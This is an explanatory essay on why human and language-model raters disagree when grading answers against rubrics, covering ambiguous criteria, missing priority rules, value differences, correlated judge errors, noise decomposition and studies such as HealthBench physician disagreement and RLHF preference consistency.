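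The rubric alone therefore can't cause a split vote. Conflicting criteria split a panel only if raters rank the criteria differently or choose arbitrarily. If all five members of panel B had put completeness first, they would have voted 5 to 0 under the same faulty rubric. Ambiguous wording likewise splits a panel only if its members read it differently. Different values also cause a split only if the rubric leaves room for them to affect the vote, since raters can follow a rule they dislike.

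| | Raters have the same values | Raters have different values |
|---|---|---|
| The rubric settles the case | They agree, apart from mistakes | They agree, unless someone overrides the rubric |
| The rubric leaves the case open | They may agree, read the words differently or choose arbitrarily | They are likely to split along the lines of their values |

Panel B belongs in the bottom right cell if its members rank completeness and calm differently because they care about different things. Either a priority rule or a panel of people who all put calm first would then have prevented the split, so it is misleading to blame only the rubric or only the raters. It is more useful for the developer to ask which of the two to change. Replacing the raters would hide the missing rule, while writing the rule would fix the rubric but require the developer to choose between the raters' values.

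Panel C belongs in the same cell. Its members interpret "needlessly" the same way, but to apply it they must decide how much worry the information is worth, which the rubric doesn't specify. A numerical cut-off would make their votes agree, but the two sides would still disagree about whether it was a good one. Panel A belongs in the bottom left, because its members want the same thing from the answer but understood the instruction differently.

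Dong and colleagues cite a study that supports this joint account. Clifford and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct written principles from preference data and found that different "executors" of the same principles agreed only 73% of the time. They concluded that principles can be evaluated only together with whoever interprets them.

#### When values steer the reading

A rater's values can also affect how she reads the wording. Suppose a member of panel A takes "needlessly" in the more demanding sense because she thinks patients deserve protection from bad news. She sincerely reports a different reading of the word, but it comes from her values. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) suggests that this is common when people interpret laws. Participants read statutes and decided how they applied to simple cases. The results suggest that people find it hard to separate what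 a statute means from what they would like it to require. Asking how an ordinary reader would interpret the text helped to produce answers that were distinct from the respondents' own preferences.

Feelings about the people involved can have a similar effect. In two preregistered experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, Katz, of Bar-Ilan University, found that sympathy for a party influenced how participants applied the law. Sympathy had less influence when participants had to follow the plain meaning of the text than when they had to consider the legislature's intention or policy. Katz also cites earlier research in which sympathy biased decisions particularly when the law was ambiguous, as one would expect if values can affect decisions only where the text leaves room for interpretation.

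So raters who read a rubric differently may still differ in values. If a developer defined "needlessly", the protective rater might base her objection on another word instead, for instance by deciding that a frightening list of causes isn't "in full" without reassurance. The votes on single criteria would then show a new split on completeness and none on calm. A developer who looked only at the latest votes would conclude that a second criterion was ambiguous, when the same value had caused both splits.

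### An audit of criterion votes

In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) use votes on single criteria to look for faults in a set of criteria before anyone settles on final labels. They want to distinguish criteria that raters can't apply consistently from criteria that are clear but lead to more than one label. These faults resemble those in panels A and B.

Their task was to sort sentences from commercial documents by the reason each one gives for buying something. Experts in procurement, the buying of goods and services for organisations, wanted every sentence in exactly one of four categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, or no persuasive value. They wrote three yes-or-no criteria for each of the first three categories. One is whether the sentence mentions "financial gain, cost reduction, or measurable return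 on investment". A rater should answer yes only if the sentence states the benefit explicitly.

Rair and colleagues applied the nine criteria to 4,699 sentences, mostly in French, from 65 documents. The raters were five language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model judged one sentence on one criterion at a time, so it could not adjust its answer to fit a label or its verdicts on other criteria.

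#### Criteria that produce near-ties

Most of the criteria don't apply to most of the sentences. Five models that all answer no to a sentence about office furniture will make a criterion on legal compliance look very reliable. Rair and colleagues therefore count only sentences on which at least t models answered yes, and they set t to 1 in their main analysis. If v is the number of yes votes that a sentence gets on criterion q, then

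π_q(k | t) = (number of sentences with v = k) / (number of sentences with v ≥ t)

is the share of these sentences with exactly k yes votes. With five models, the near-tie rate is π_q(2 | 1) + π_q(3 | 1), the share on which the models split 3 to 2 in either direction. A criterion with a high near-tie rate is what they call unstable.

| Criterion | Sentences with at least one yes | Near-ties | Unanimous yes |
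|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory requirement | 482 | 38.2% | 20.1% |
| User well-being | 458 | 35.8% | 15.9% |
| Brand reputation | 826 | 34.0% | 13.7% |
| Perceived quality | 1,130 | 23.3% | 44.9% |

The disagreement was concentrated in the first three of these criteria. To check whether this depended on the choice of models, Rair and colleagues added a sixth model and tried every panel of five. The near-tie rate for "mandatory requirement" ranged from 29.5% to 38.2%. The paper gives both figures, in different places, as the rate for the main panel. "Mandatory requirement" and "brand reputation" were among the three least stable criteria in all six panels, and "user well-being" was among them in four. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

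Rair and colleagues attribute the near-ties on "mandatory requirement" to a missing decision policy, since "mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or for practical reasons. This is plausible, but "mandatory" is only in the criterion's name. The question in the prompt was whether the sentence frames an action as necessary to avoid danger or sanction, or to guarantee minimum protection. If unclear wording caused the near-ties, the unclear words are more likely to be "necessary" or "minimum protection".

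Some of the instability arises because one model rarely answers yes. On "brand reputation", Qwen answered yes for 3.2% of all sentences, or about 150, while GPT-4.1-mini did so for 13.0%. A unanimous yes needs Qwen's vote, so at most 18% of the 826 sentences could have received one, and 13.7% did. A strict rater can therefore make any criterion look less stable.

But the strictness may have come from a different reading of the criterion. Rair and colleagues examined the disputed sentences by hand and found that the reputation criterion covered both verifiable recognition, such as a certificate or an award, and a generally positive image. They concluded that strict models accepted only verifiable recognition, while permissive models accepted both.

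The experts then replaced the criterion with two others. One covers only labels, certificates, awards and other third-party recognition, and the other combines positive image with perceived quality. The near-tie rate was 28.6% for the first, which applied to only 84 sentences, and 32.0% for the second, compared with 23.3% for the old perceived-quality criterion that the second absorbed. The revision separated two meanings that the experts had treated as one, but it also moved some of the disagreement into a criterion that had been fairly stable.

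#### Criteria that lead to several labels

The other fault is overlap. A category is active for a sentence if at least one of its three criteria gets t or more yes votes, and a sentence is "covered" if it has at least one active category. If m is the number of active categories for a sentence, then

overlap = (number of sentences with m ≥ 2) / (number of sentences with m ≥ 1).

When one yes vote was enough to activate a category (t = 1), the models covered 1,951 sentences, and 870 of these (44.6%) had two or three active categories. This threshold can overstate overlap, because two models can each activate a different category without either activating both. But overlap was still 36.4% when a category needed at least three yes votes. Raters can agree that "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" mentions both speed and ease of use and still choose different labels, because they have no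 rule for which takes priority. Panel B has the same problem.

Rair and colleagues also locate the overlap by calculating what share of the sentences that engage one criterion also engage another. Of the sentences that engaged "operational benefit", 95% also engaged "perceived quality", but only 37% of those that engaged "perceived quality" also engaged "operational benefit". Operational benefit looks almost like a special case of perceived quality, which covers any "visible, tangible, or positively perceived impact" on the environment, usage or user experience. Almost any benefit could fit that description. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the breadth of "perceived quality", and narrowing that criterion would remove that part without a rule for choosing between labels.

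An example in the paper supports this. The models activated both performance and user experience for "Designed to generate savings and be profitable", including a vote for perceived quality. Four of the five human experts put the sentence under performance, one found no persuasive value in it, and none chose user experience. But the experts split 3 to 2 between the two categories on a sentence about improving farm performance "while promoting sustainable development of local agriculture", which seems to offer two kinds of benefit.

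#### The check against human experts

The five experts each assigned one category to each of 389 different sentences. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.28. They had earlier helped settle what the categories meant, so unfamiliarity with the scheme is an unlikely explanation. Some of the disagreement came from individual experts being inconsistent, since they repeated their own label on only about 71% to 90% of the sentences they saw twice.

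Rair and colleagues used only the covered sentences to compare the category pairs that divided the experts with the pairs that the models activated together.

| Pair of categories | Both active according to the models | Experts split between them |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and user experience | 83.8% | 37.5% |
| Performance and obligation | 44.4% | 16.5% |
| User experience and obligation | 50.7% | 14.9% |

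The pair that overlapped most also divided the experts most, which is useful evidence because the experts never saw the models' votes. The other two pairs are in opposite orders in the two columns, although the differences are small, so the match depends mainly on one of the three pairs. Rair and colleagues go too far when they say that the match confirms stable flaws in the scheme and rules out quirks of the models.

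The experts also gave only categories, not verdicts on the nine criteria, so the check can't show that people's verdicts on "mandatory requirement" are as unstable as the models'. It also can't show that the experts agreed about a sentence's benefits and differed only over which to put first. An expert who chose performance may not have thought the sentence mentioned user experience at all.

#### Applying the method to a reward rubric

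Sorting sales text is very different from grading answers for a reward, and overlap between categories is only roughly comparable to conflict between criteria. Categories overlap when a sentence meets the criteria for two of them but the rater may choose only one. In a reward rubric, an answer that meets two criteria gets credit for both, and conflict arises when it meets one and misses the other, as in the cancer example. A developer could adapt the method by finding answers that raters agree meet one criterion and miss another, then checking how often those raters split on the overall verdict. Frequent splits would suggest that the rubric lacks a rule for which criterion takes priority.

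The near-tie rate needs less adaptation, but it doesn't isolate value differences. Rair and colleagues list legitimate plurality as a third source of disagreement, after unclear criteria and overlap, and accept that an unstable criterion may reflect either unclear wording or legitimate variation between raters. The votes on "needlessly" in panels A and C would each count as one near-tie. In both cases the method would direct a developer to the right criterion, but it wouldn't show whether to define the criterion or ask whose values it should follow.

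### Why agreement does not clear a rubric

A unanimous vote doesn't prove that a rubric is sound. If a faulty rubric produces a split only when raters differ in some relevant way, raters who are alike in that way can agree every time despite its faults. Agreement shows that a rubric is sound only if four conditions hold, and any of them can fail. The answers must test the rubric's doubtful parts, and the panel must include people who would read or rank the criteria differently. The raters must also have based their verdicts on what the rubric requires, and their shared verdict must be the one the rubric's author intended.

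#### Answers that never test the rubric

If every answer is both complete and calm, the votes won't show that the rubric lacks a rule for which criterion takes priority. Raters will also agree almost perfectly on a criterion about drug doses if few answers mention a drug. Rair and colleagues count only cases where at least one rater thinks a criterion applies. This deals with the second problem but not the first, since all the raters may think that both criteria apply and are met.

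#### Panels that share a priority or a blind spot

If one rater in five would put calm before completeness and the other four would do the reverse, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including nobody who puts calm first. That panel will pass every complete but alarming answer by 5 to 0. Having the same panel rate more answers won't reveal that the rubric lacks a rule for which criterion comes first, because all five raters apply the same unwritten rule, so it would take different raters to reveal the gap.

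Adding model judges may not supply the missing variety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Their main panel had five open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt, which they counted as ten judges. The judges chose the better of two responses in a dataset with reference answers. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the panel carries about as much independent information as

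n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, this gives about 3.5. Three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. The formula describes how uncertain the panel's average is. It doesn't mean that one or two of the models would give the same majority verdicts as all three.

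*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a more direct example of a shared misreading. All nine model judges gave the wrong label to 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In about half of these errors, the judges labelled an item a contradiction when the reference label was something else, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions. The models seem to use a broader definition of contradiction than the one behind the reference labels. A developer without those labels would have seen a unanimous vote and probably concluded that the term was clear.

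Human panels can have the same weakness. Rair and colleagues point out that people who share a profession or employer may apply criteria in similar ways. They add that high unanimity on a badly specified criterion may only mean that everyone is misapplying it in the same way.

#### Agreement that comes from the shape of the rubric

Raters may also agree because the rubric makes them look at the same few features, whether or not these are the ones that matter. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, studied this with three model judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which scored answers to 100 writing tasks. In one condition, each judge recalled knowledge about the task, wrote its own rubric and scored the answers with it. In another, each judge wrote its own scoring criteria under the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity).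 In a third, they shared a complete rubric written by Claude. The table gives the average correlation between the judges' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing. The figures for the complete rubric cover only Gemini and GPT.

| What the judges shared | Answers by DeepSeek-R1 | Answers by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Five headings | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric | 0.61 | 0.65 |

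Sharing five words more than doubled the correlation, while sharing the full text of the criteria added little or nothing. Song and colleagues conclude that the structure of a rubric accounts for about 62% of the agreement between judges. The figure appears to come from averaging the two columns, which gives a rise in correlation from about 0.24 to 0.62. That rise of 0.38 is about 62% of the final correlation. Correlations don't divide into shares like this, so the percentage has no clear meaning, but the rise is large for both sets of answers.

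Song and colleagues call much of the agreement an illusion. A more ordinary explanation is that judges who write their own rubrics measure different things, so we shouldn't expect their scores to match closely. Common headings lead them to answer similar questions, which is a legitimate purpose of a rubric. Still, the result shows that judges can agree well without sharing any criteria under the headings. High agreement on a finished rubric is therefore weak evidence that its detailed wording is clear, or even that the judges relied on that wording. The experiment covered answers from only two models and had no human scores, so it can't establish which condition produced the most accurate scores.

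In one of their cases, the judges agreed but missed the main fault in an answer. A model wrote an investment pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China, which the government had banned in 2021. With the ordinary rubric, the judges gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its format and projections. When they had to recall relevant knowledge and write their own rubrics first, GPT gave it 3.7, Claude 6.5 and Gemini 9.9. The disagreement was more informative than the earlier consensus because two of the three scores now reflected serious problems with the business plan. The unanimous praise had not shown that a rubric for such pitches needs a criterion on whether the business is legal.

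#### A shared verdict that the author did not intend

Raters can agree on what the wording means and still be wrong about what the author wanted. Rao and Callison-Burch compared model judges with human raters on seven sets of texts graded on ordered scales. The judges included three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted score without writing reasoning. On all seven sets, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. The language models also repeated 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

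The difference was especially large for essays by learners of English. Human raters put 36.3% of the scores in the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the criteria given to the models didn't mention, such as how many errors to forgive in a good essay. Agreement within either group would then hide the gap in the criteria, because the human raters all fill it from their training and the models all fill it in another way.

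Rao and Callison-Burch don't claim to have established this. Overly literal reading, similar training data and a tendency to avoid top marks could also explain the low scores. In one of its settings, a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, came close to human accuracy on the essays, so at least one model could do well without the missing conventions. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items that had divided the raters. The models gave the same answer on those items, and calling it a mistake depends on trusting the average human score.

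In medicine, a shared lenient threshold could affect safety. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with clinicians on whether 50 answers responded appropriately when important information was missing. All four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once relative to the human reference. Adding more judges with the same tendency would make the panel's verdict more stable without bringing it closer to the clinicians'.

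Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing whether the essay criteria lacked a convention by giving the same text to people without the raters' training. If those people also scored the essays low, the models' training would be a less likely explanation, and the developer would have good reason to write the convention down.

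## What repeated ratings and variance analysis add

Panels A and C cast identical votes, although panel A's members read "needlessly" in two ways and panel C's members had different values. With one vote per rater on one answer, a developer can't tell whether the raters would vote the same way next month, or whether the two dissenters also differ from the others on similar answers. To find out, the developer can ask the same people to rate many answers, and to rate some of the answers twice.

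### Dividing a verdict into effects

Call one answer, judged on one criterion, a case. If several raters judge many cases, a statistician can treat each verdict as an overall average plus these effects:

| Effect | What it captures | Kind of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Some criteria are easier to meet than others | None |
| Case | Some answers meet the criterion better than others | None |
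| Rater | This rater is more lenient or strict than others in general | Level noise |
| Rater × criterion | This rater is unusually lenient or strict on this criterion | Pattern noise |
| Rater × case | This rater sees this particular case differently | Pattern noise |
| Occasion | This rater would decide differently on another day | Occasion noise |

The names of the three kinds of noise come from *Noise* (2021), in which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examine why professionals reach different judgments on the same case. They count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, but here pattern noise means only the part that stays the same from day to day.

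If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the verdicts, so each effect has a share. This is the approach of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The theory also shows what extra ratings achieve. Let L, P and O be the variances of level, pattern and occasion noise. If n raters each judge a case k times, the variance of their average verdict due to noise is

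(L + P)/n + O/(nk).

Asking the same raters again reduces only the last term. Ten ratings from one person show that person's view precisely, but they don't bring it closer to other people's.

A rater effect near zero doesn't mean that raters agree. Suppose two raters judge the same answers and pass these shares of them:

| | "Gives the possible causes in full" | "Does not alarm the user needlessly" | Average |
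|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Rater 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Both raters pass 60% overall, so there is no level noise. But rater 1 is 10 points more lenient than the pair's average on completeness and 10 points stricter on calm, and the reverse is true of rater 2. The rater × criterion effect accounts for all of this difference.

Repeated ratings are the only way to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Suppose two raters would pass a case with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on any given day. Rater 1 gives different verdicts on two occasions with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for rater 2. If w is the average of these two rates, the probability that the raters disagree with each other is

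b = w + (p₁ − p₂)².

The first term is occasion noise and the second is the stable difference between the raters. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, they disagree with each other 66% of the time and with themselves 30% of the time on average, so slightly under half of their disagreement is occasion noise. This calculation only works if the raters have forgotten their earlier verdicts and haven't changed their minds for good reasons.

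### What each cause predicts

In a hypothetical panel D, members have no view about the cancer answer, and each passes it at random with probability 0.6. A 3 to 2 vote is the most likely result, so the panel can easily look like the others. But each member would give a different verdict on a second occasion 48% of the time, which is also how often two members disagree, so all of their disagreement is occasion noise. Panels A and C have no occasion noise because their members don't change their votes.

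Different causes therefore predict different results when raters judge a case again or judge further cases:

| Cause | Same rater, same case | Same rater, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary or careless choice | Verdict often changes | No consistent pattern |
| General strictness | Verdict stays the same | Stricter on every criterion |
| Settled private reading of a word | Verdict stays the same | Differs from others where that word decides the case |
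| Value difference | Verdict stays the same | Differs from others where that value decides the case |
| No priority rule | Overall verdict is stable only if the rater has a personal priority | Differs from others where the criteria conflict |

Repeated ratings help explain why panel B agreed on both criteria but split overall. If its members give the same overall verdicts a month later, and judge other complete but alarming answers the same way, each probably has a personal rule about which criterion comes first. If their verdicts change, they are choosing arbitrarily. The rubric needs a priority rule in both cases, but only the first requires the developer to choose between opinions the raters hold.

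Repeated ratings don't help to distinguish panel A from panel C. A rater who always takes "needlessly" to mean "more than is needed to convey the information" will keep failing frightening answers. So will a rater who thinks warning of a remote risk doesn't justify the worry it causes. Both produce the same stable rater × criterion effect, and more ratings only measure it more precisely.

Differences in knowledge can be equally stable. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give an invented example in which two annotators check the same claims twice. One says both times that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, while the other denies it both times because they lack medical expertise. One annotator also answers correctly whether Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, but gets it wrong the second time through fatigue or distraction.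 A second rating separates the lapse from the gap in knowledge, but it wouldn't separate that gap from a difference in values.

A rater's verdicts on other criteria give weak evidence of whether their strictness comes from their values or from how they read the word "needlessly". Someone who wants to protect patients from fear might also be strict about blunt wording or grim statistics, even where the criteria don't contain that word. A personal reading of the word should affect only the criteria that use it. The evidence is weak because a rater may read several words in a demanding way, or hold a value that matters for only one criterion.

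Unstable ratings can also come from ambiguous wording. A rater who sees two readings of "needlessly" may use one on Monday and the other on Friday. Her verdicts would then look as arbitrary as panel D's, even though defining the word would make them stable.

### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. To check how well a model could grade answers, OpenAI had physicians judge whether the answers met 34 criteria. It suggested several reasons why the physicians disagreed, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations and differences in risk tolerance. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to find out where the disagreement lies. They analyzed 60,896 met-or-not-met verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

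They first divided the variance of the verdicts into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physician share measures general leniency, and it is small. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns reduced the proportion of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. But the physician share doesn't measure differences in priorities, since raters 1 and 2 in the earlier example would add nothing to it.

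Borgohain and Mariathas report in their discussion of limits that adding a physician × criterion effect halved the criterion share of the variance and left the residual unchanged. They don't give the exact figures, but if the other half went to the new effect, that effect accounts for about 8% of the variance, over three times as much as leniency. Some physicians would then be consistently stricter than their colleagues on particular criteria. We would expect this pattern if physicians held different values, but also if each had their own reading of the wording.

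#### What the residual contains

Borgohain and Mariathas equate the 81.8% residual with pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the noise, because their model has no separate effect for the case. If the physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the answers still counts towards the residual.

The other reported figures allow a rough correction. Two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, and for yes-or-no verdicts the variance between raters on the same case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind accounts for about 61% of it. At least 23 points of the 81.8% must therefore come from differences between answers that the physicians agree about. The main finding still holds, though with a lower figure, because general leniency doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

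#### How much depends on the criterion

The researchers also tested how well the criterion predicts whether physicians disagree on a case. It explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method. They conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much.

The percentage makes the differences between criteria look smaller than they are. Whether two physicians split on a case is a yes-or-no outcome, which is hard to predict even when the underlying rates differ a lot. With an average rate of 22.7%, the variance of that outcome is 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.175. The simplest method's figure, 3.9% of that variance, is 0.0068, or a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Physicians would split on about 31% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation above the average and about 14% for one equally far below. A developer would want to look at the worst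 criteria first, as with the few unstable criteria that Rair and colleagues found.

The share also measures only differences between criteria. If all 34 criteria were equally vague, the share would be zero, even though rewording them might still prevent many disagreements.

Borgohain and Mariathas also had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). The models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative, with a kappa of about 0.43. Physicians disagreed more on criteria with more normative language, but wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. The result is also hard to interpret because words that call for a value judgment, such as "appropriate", tend to be vague.

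#### Missing information in the prompt

The strongest result concerns uncertainty in the prompts. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled prompts as containing reducible uncertainty, which more information could remove, or only irreducible uncertainty, where medicine has no clear answer.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Cases with a split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
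| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed more when the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously (reducible uncertainty), but not noticeably more when the medicine itself was uncertain. The odds of a split, meaning the split cases divided by the others, were 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 with reducible uncertainty and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 with none, an odds ratio of 2.55.

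Borgohain and Mariathas point out that these labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. The practical effect could be larger than this suggests. If the split rate for prompts with reducible uncertainty fell to 13.2%, there would be about 500 fewer splits out of roughly 1,640, or nearly a third. That assumes the missing information causes the extra splits. The researchers didn't hold the criterion constant, so prompts with missing information may also have faced harder criteria.

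"Reducible uncertainty" describes the medical prompt, not the rubric's text. The finding therefore supports writing fuller prompts, but it doesn't show how much disagreement comes from ambiguous criteria.

#### What the data can't separate

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. When they disagreed, there was no majority to show which of them had the unusual view. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this but also conclude that the disagreement largely reflects pattern noise.

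By the formula above, the share of disagreement due to occasion noise depends on how often a physician would contradict her own earlier verdict. If she did so in 11% of cases, occasion noise would account for half of the 22% disagreement between physicians. The researchers suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on a study of pathologists.

### How often people contradict themselves

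In that study, Jackson and colleagues (2017) had pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, the second reading matched the first only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another study of breast biopsies, in which pathologists agreed with other experts' readings of atypia 48% of the time. So for atypia, pathologists agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with others. Slides with atypia are unusually difficult, though, and pathologists probably contradict themselves less on ordinary cases. The procurement experts in the audit by Rair and colleagues also contradicted themselves less often than the pathologists did on atypia.

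Figures on how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels are scarce, because researchers usually measure only agreement between annotators. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) argues that they should also measure this intra-annotator agreement.

A small study by Shvets (2026), *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, shows how unstable one person's labels can be. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "preparation", "exchange" or "return". The reader did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels had kappas of only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

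In two of the myths, the reader tended to start the same label one step earlier or later than before. This looks more like the result of a vague threshold than of carelessness, because the labels had names but no definitions of where one stage ends and the next begins. It is an example of how unclear categories can produce occasion noise in one person. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single reader and a task very unlike grading answers.

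Shvets also had three language models repeat the task ten times each, and their labels were much more stable than the human's, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. But the models did their runs almost at once, while the human waited weeks or months, so the figures don't show that models have steadier judgment. When a developer uses a model as a judge, low variation between runs shows only that its labels are consistent, and the model may be repeating the same misreading each time.

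### Verdicts without a settled preference

People may also contradict themselves because they had no preference to begin with. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who train models on human preference labels (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) debate how to combine people's preferences before checking that the labels record any. It draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many survey respondents gave nearly random answers to the same policy question at different times. He called these answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have since found that people also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

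The argument matters for panel C, whose members had firm views about how much worry a remote risk justifies. Real raters may never have thought about that question. If they haven't, a developer who treats their votes as a conflict of values would be trying to represent opinions that nobody holds.

Ghafouri and colleagues list signs by which researchers can recognise different kinds of response:

| What the verdict records | Diagnostic sign | Suggested response |
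|---|---|---|
| No attitude | Low test-retest reliability: the rater scores the same item differently later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| A preference constructed on the spot | The verdict changes when equivalent content has different wording | Ask the question more carefully |
| A failure to do the task properly | Illogical scores, or a choice that changes with the order of the answers | Fix the task or screen the raters |
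| A different interpretation of the question | Groups respond differently to the same item, although each rater is consistent | Fix the question |
| A genuine preference | Stable over time and across equivalent wordings | Use it for training |

Order invariance means making the same choice whichever answer comes first. It is easy to test because the test needs no new material. A rater who fails may be saving effort by picking the first acceptable answer.

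The researchers looked for these signs in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated very similar prompts and answers. In 136 of these (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and call this typical. That median presumably leaves out everyone who was consistent, because only about 27% of annotators had any inconsistent pair.

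In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected these pairs because the scores were inconsistent, so the counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

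All 44 pairs had failed the test-retest check, so the researchers classified them by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, rather than by the diagnostic signs. They reasonably decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, but a person who rated the greeting 10 may have been comparing it with a better one.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one version of a request to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another version 0.

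Excluding inconsistent raters would also change the result. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that less consistent raters tend to be more permissive. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. A developer who filters for consistency may therefore favour raters with extreme views over those who find the cases difficult.

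The researchers acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect different interpretations. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". They suggest looking for these differences by comparing how groups respond to particular items or by asking raters how they understand the question. Comparing groups has the same limit as the rater × criterion effect, because groups can also differ in their values.

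### Strictness when the wording is clear

Raters can also differ consistently when a criterion leaves little room for interpretation. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which both raters are language models. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were each given a rubric and rated answers from 1 to 5 during training.

One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. In another case, the rubric required the answer to identify the hormone motilin and to mention the migrating motor complex, a pattern of contractions in the gut. The answer identified motilin but didn't mention the complex. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.00 and DeepSeek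 2.63.

Liu and colleagues attribute these gaps to strictness, because the criteria are explicit. They also examined 25,600 answers from four training runs and found large disagreements on about a quarter of them. GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of those. This is good evidence of level noise, because with random errors or case-by-case differences of opinion, each judge would have given the higher rating some of the time. Among the physicians in HealthBench, by contrast, general leniency explained very little.

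A rubric with clear criteria can still be unclear as a whole. The researchers' published prompt gives the judges a plain list of criteria to turn into a single rating, with no weights and no guidance on how much to deduct for a missed criterion. The motilin ratings could therefore reflect this missing guidance as well as strictness. Missing guidance explains the bone marrow ratings less convincingly, because GPT-4o-mini gave nearly full marks to an answer that contradicted the rubric. It may have been lenient or may have overlooked the contradiction, and separate verdicts on each criterion would show which.

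A constant difference in strictness shouldn't matter much for training, because a judge that takes a point off every answer leaves the differences between scores unchanged. But when Liu and colleagues trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges, its HealthBench score depended on the judge, ranging from 0.296 to 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The judges must therefore have ranked answers differently, or some may have given high marks to so many answers that their scores barely distinguished between them.

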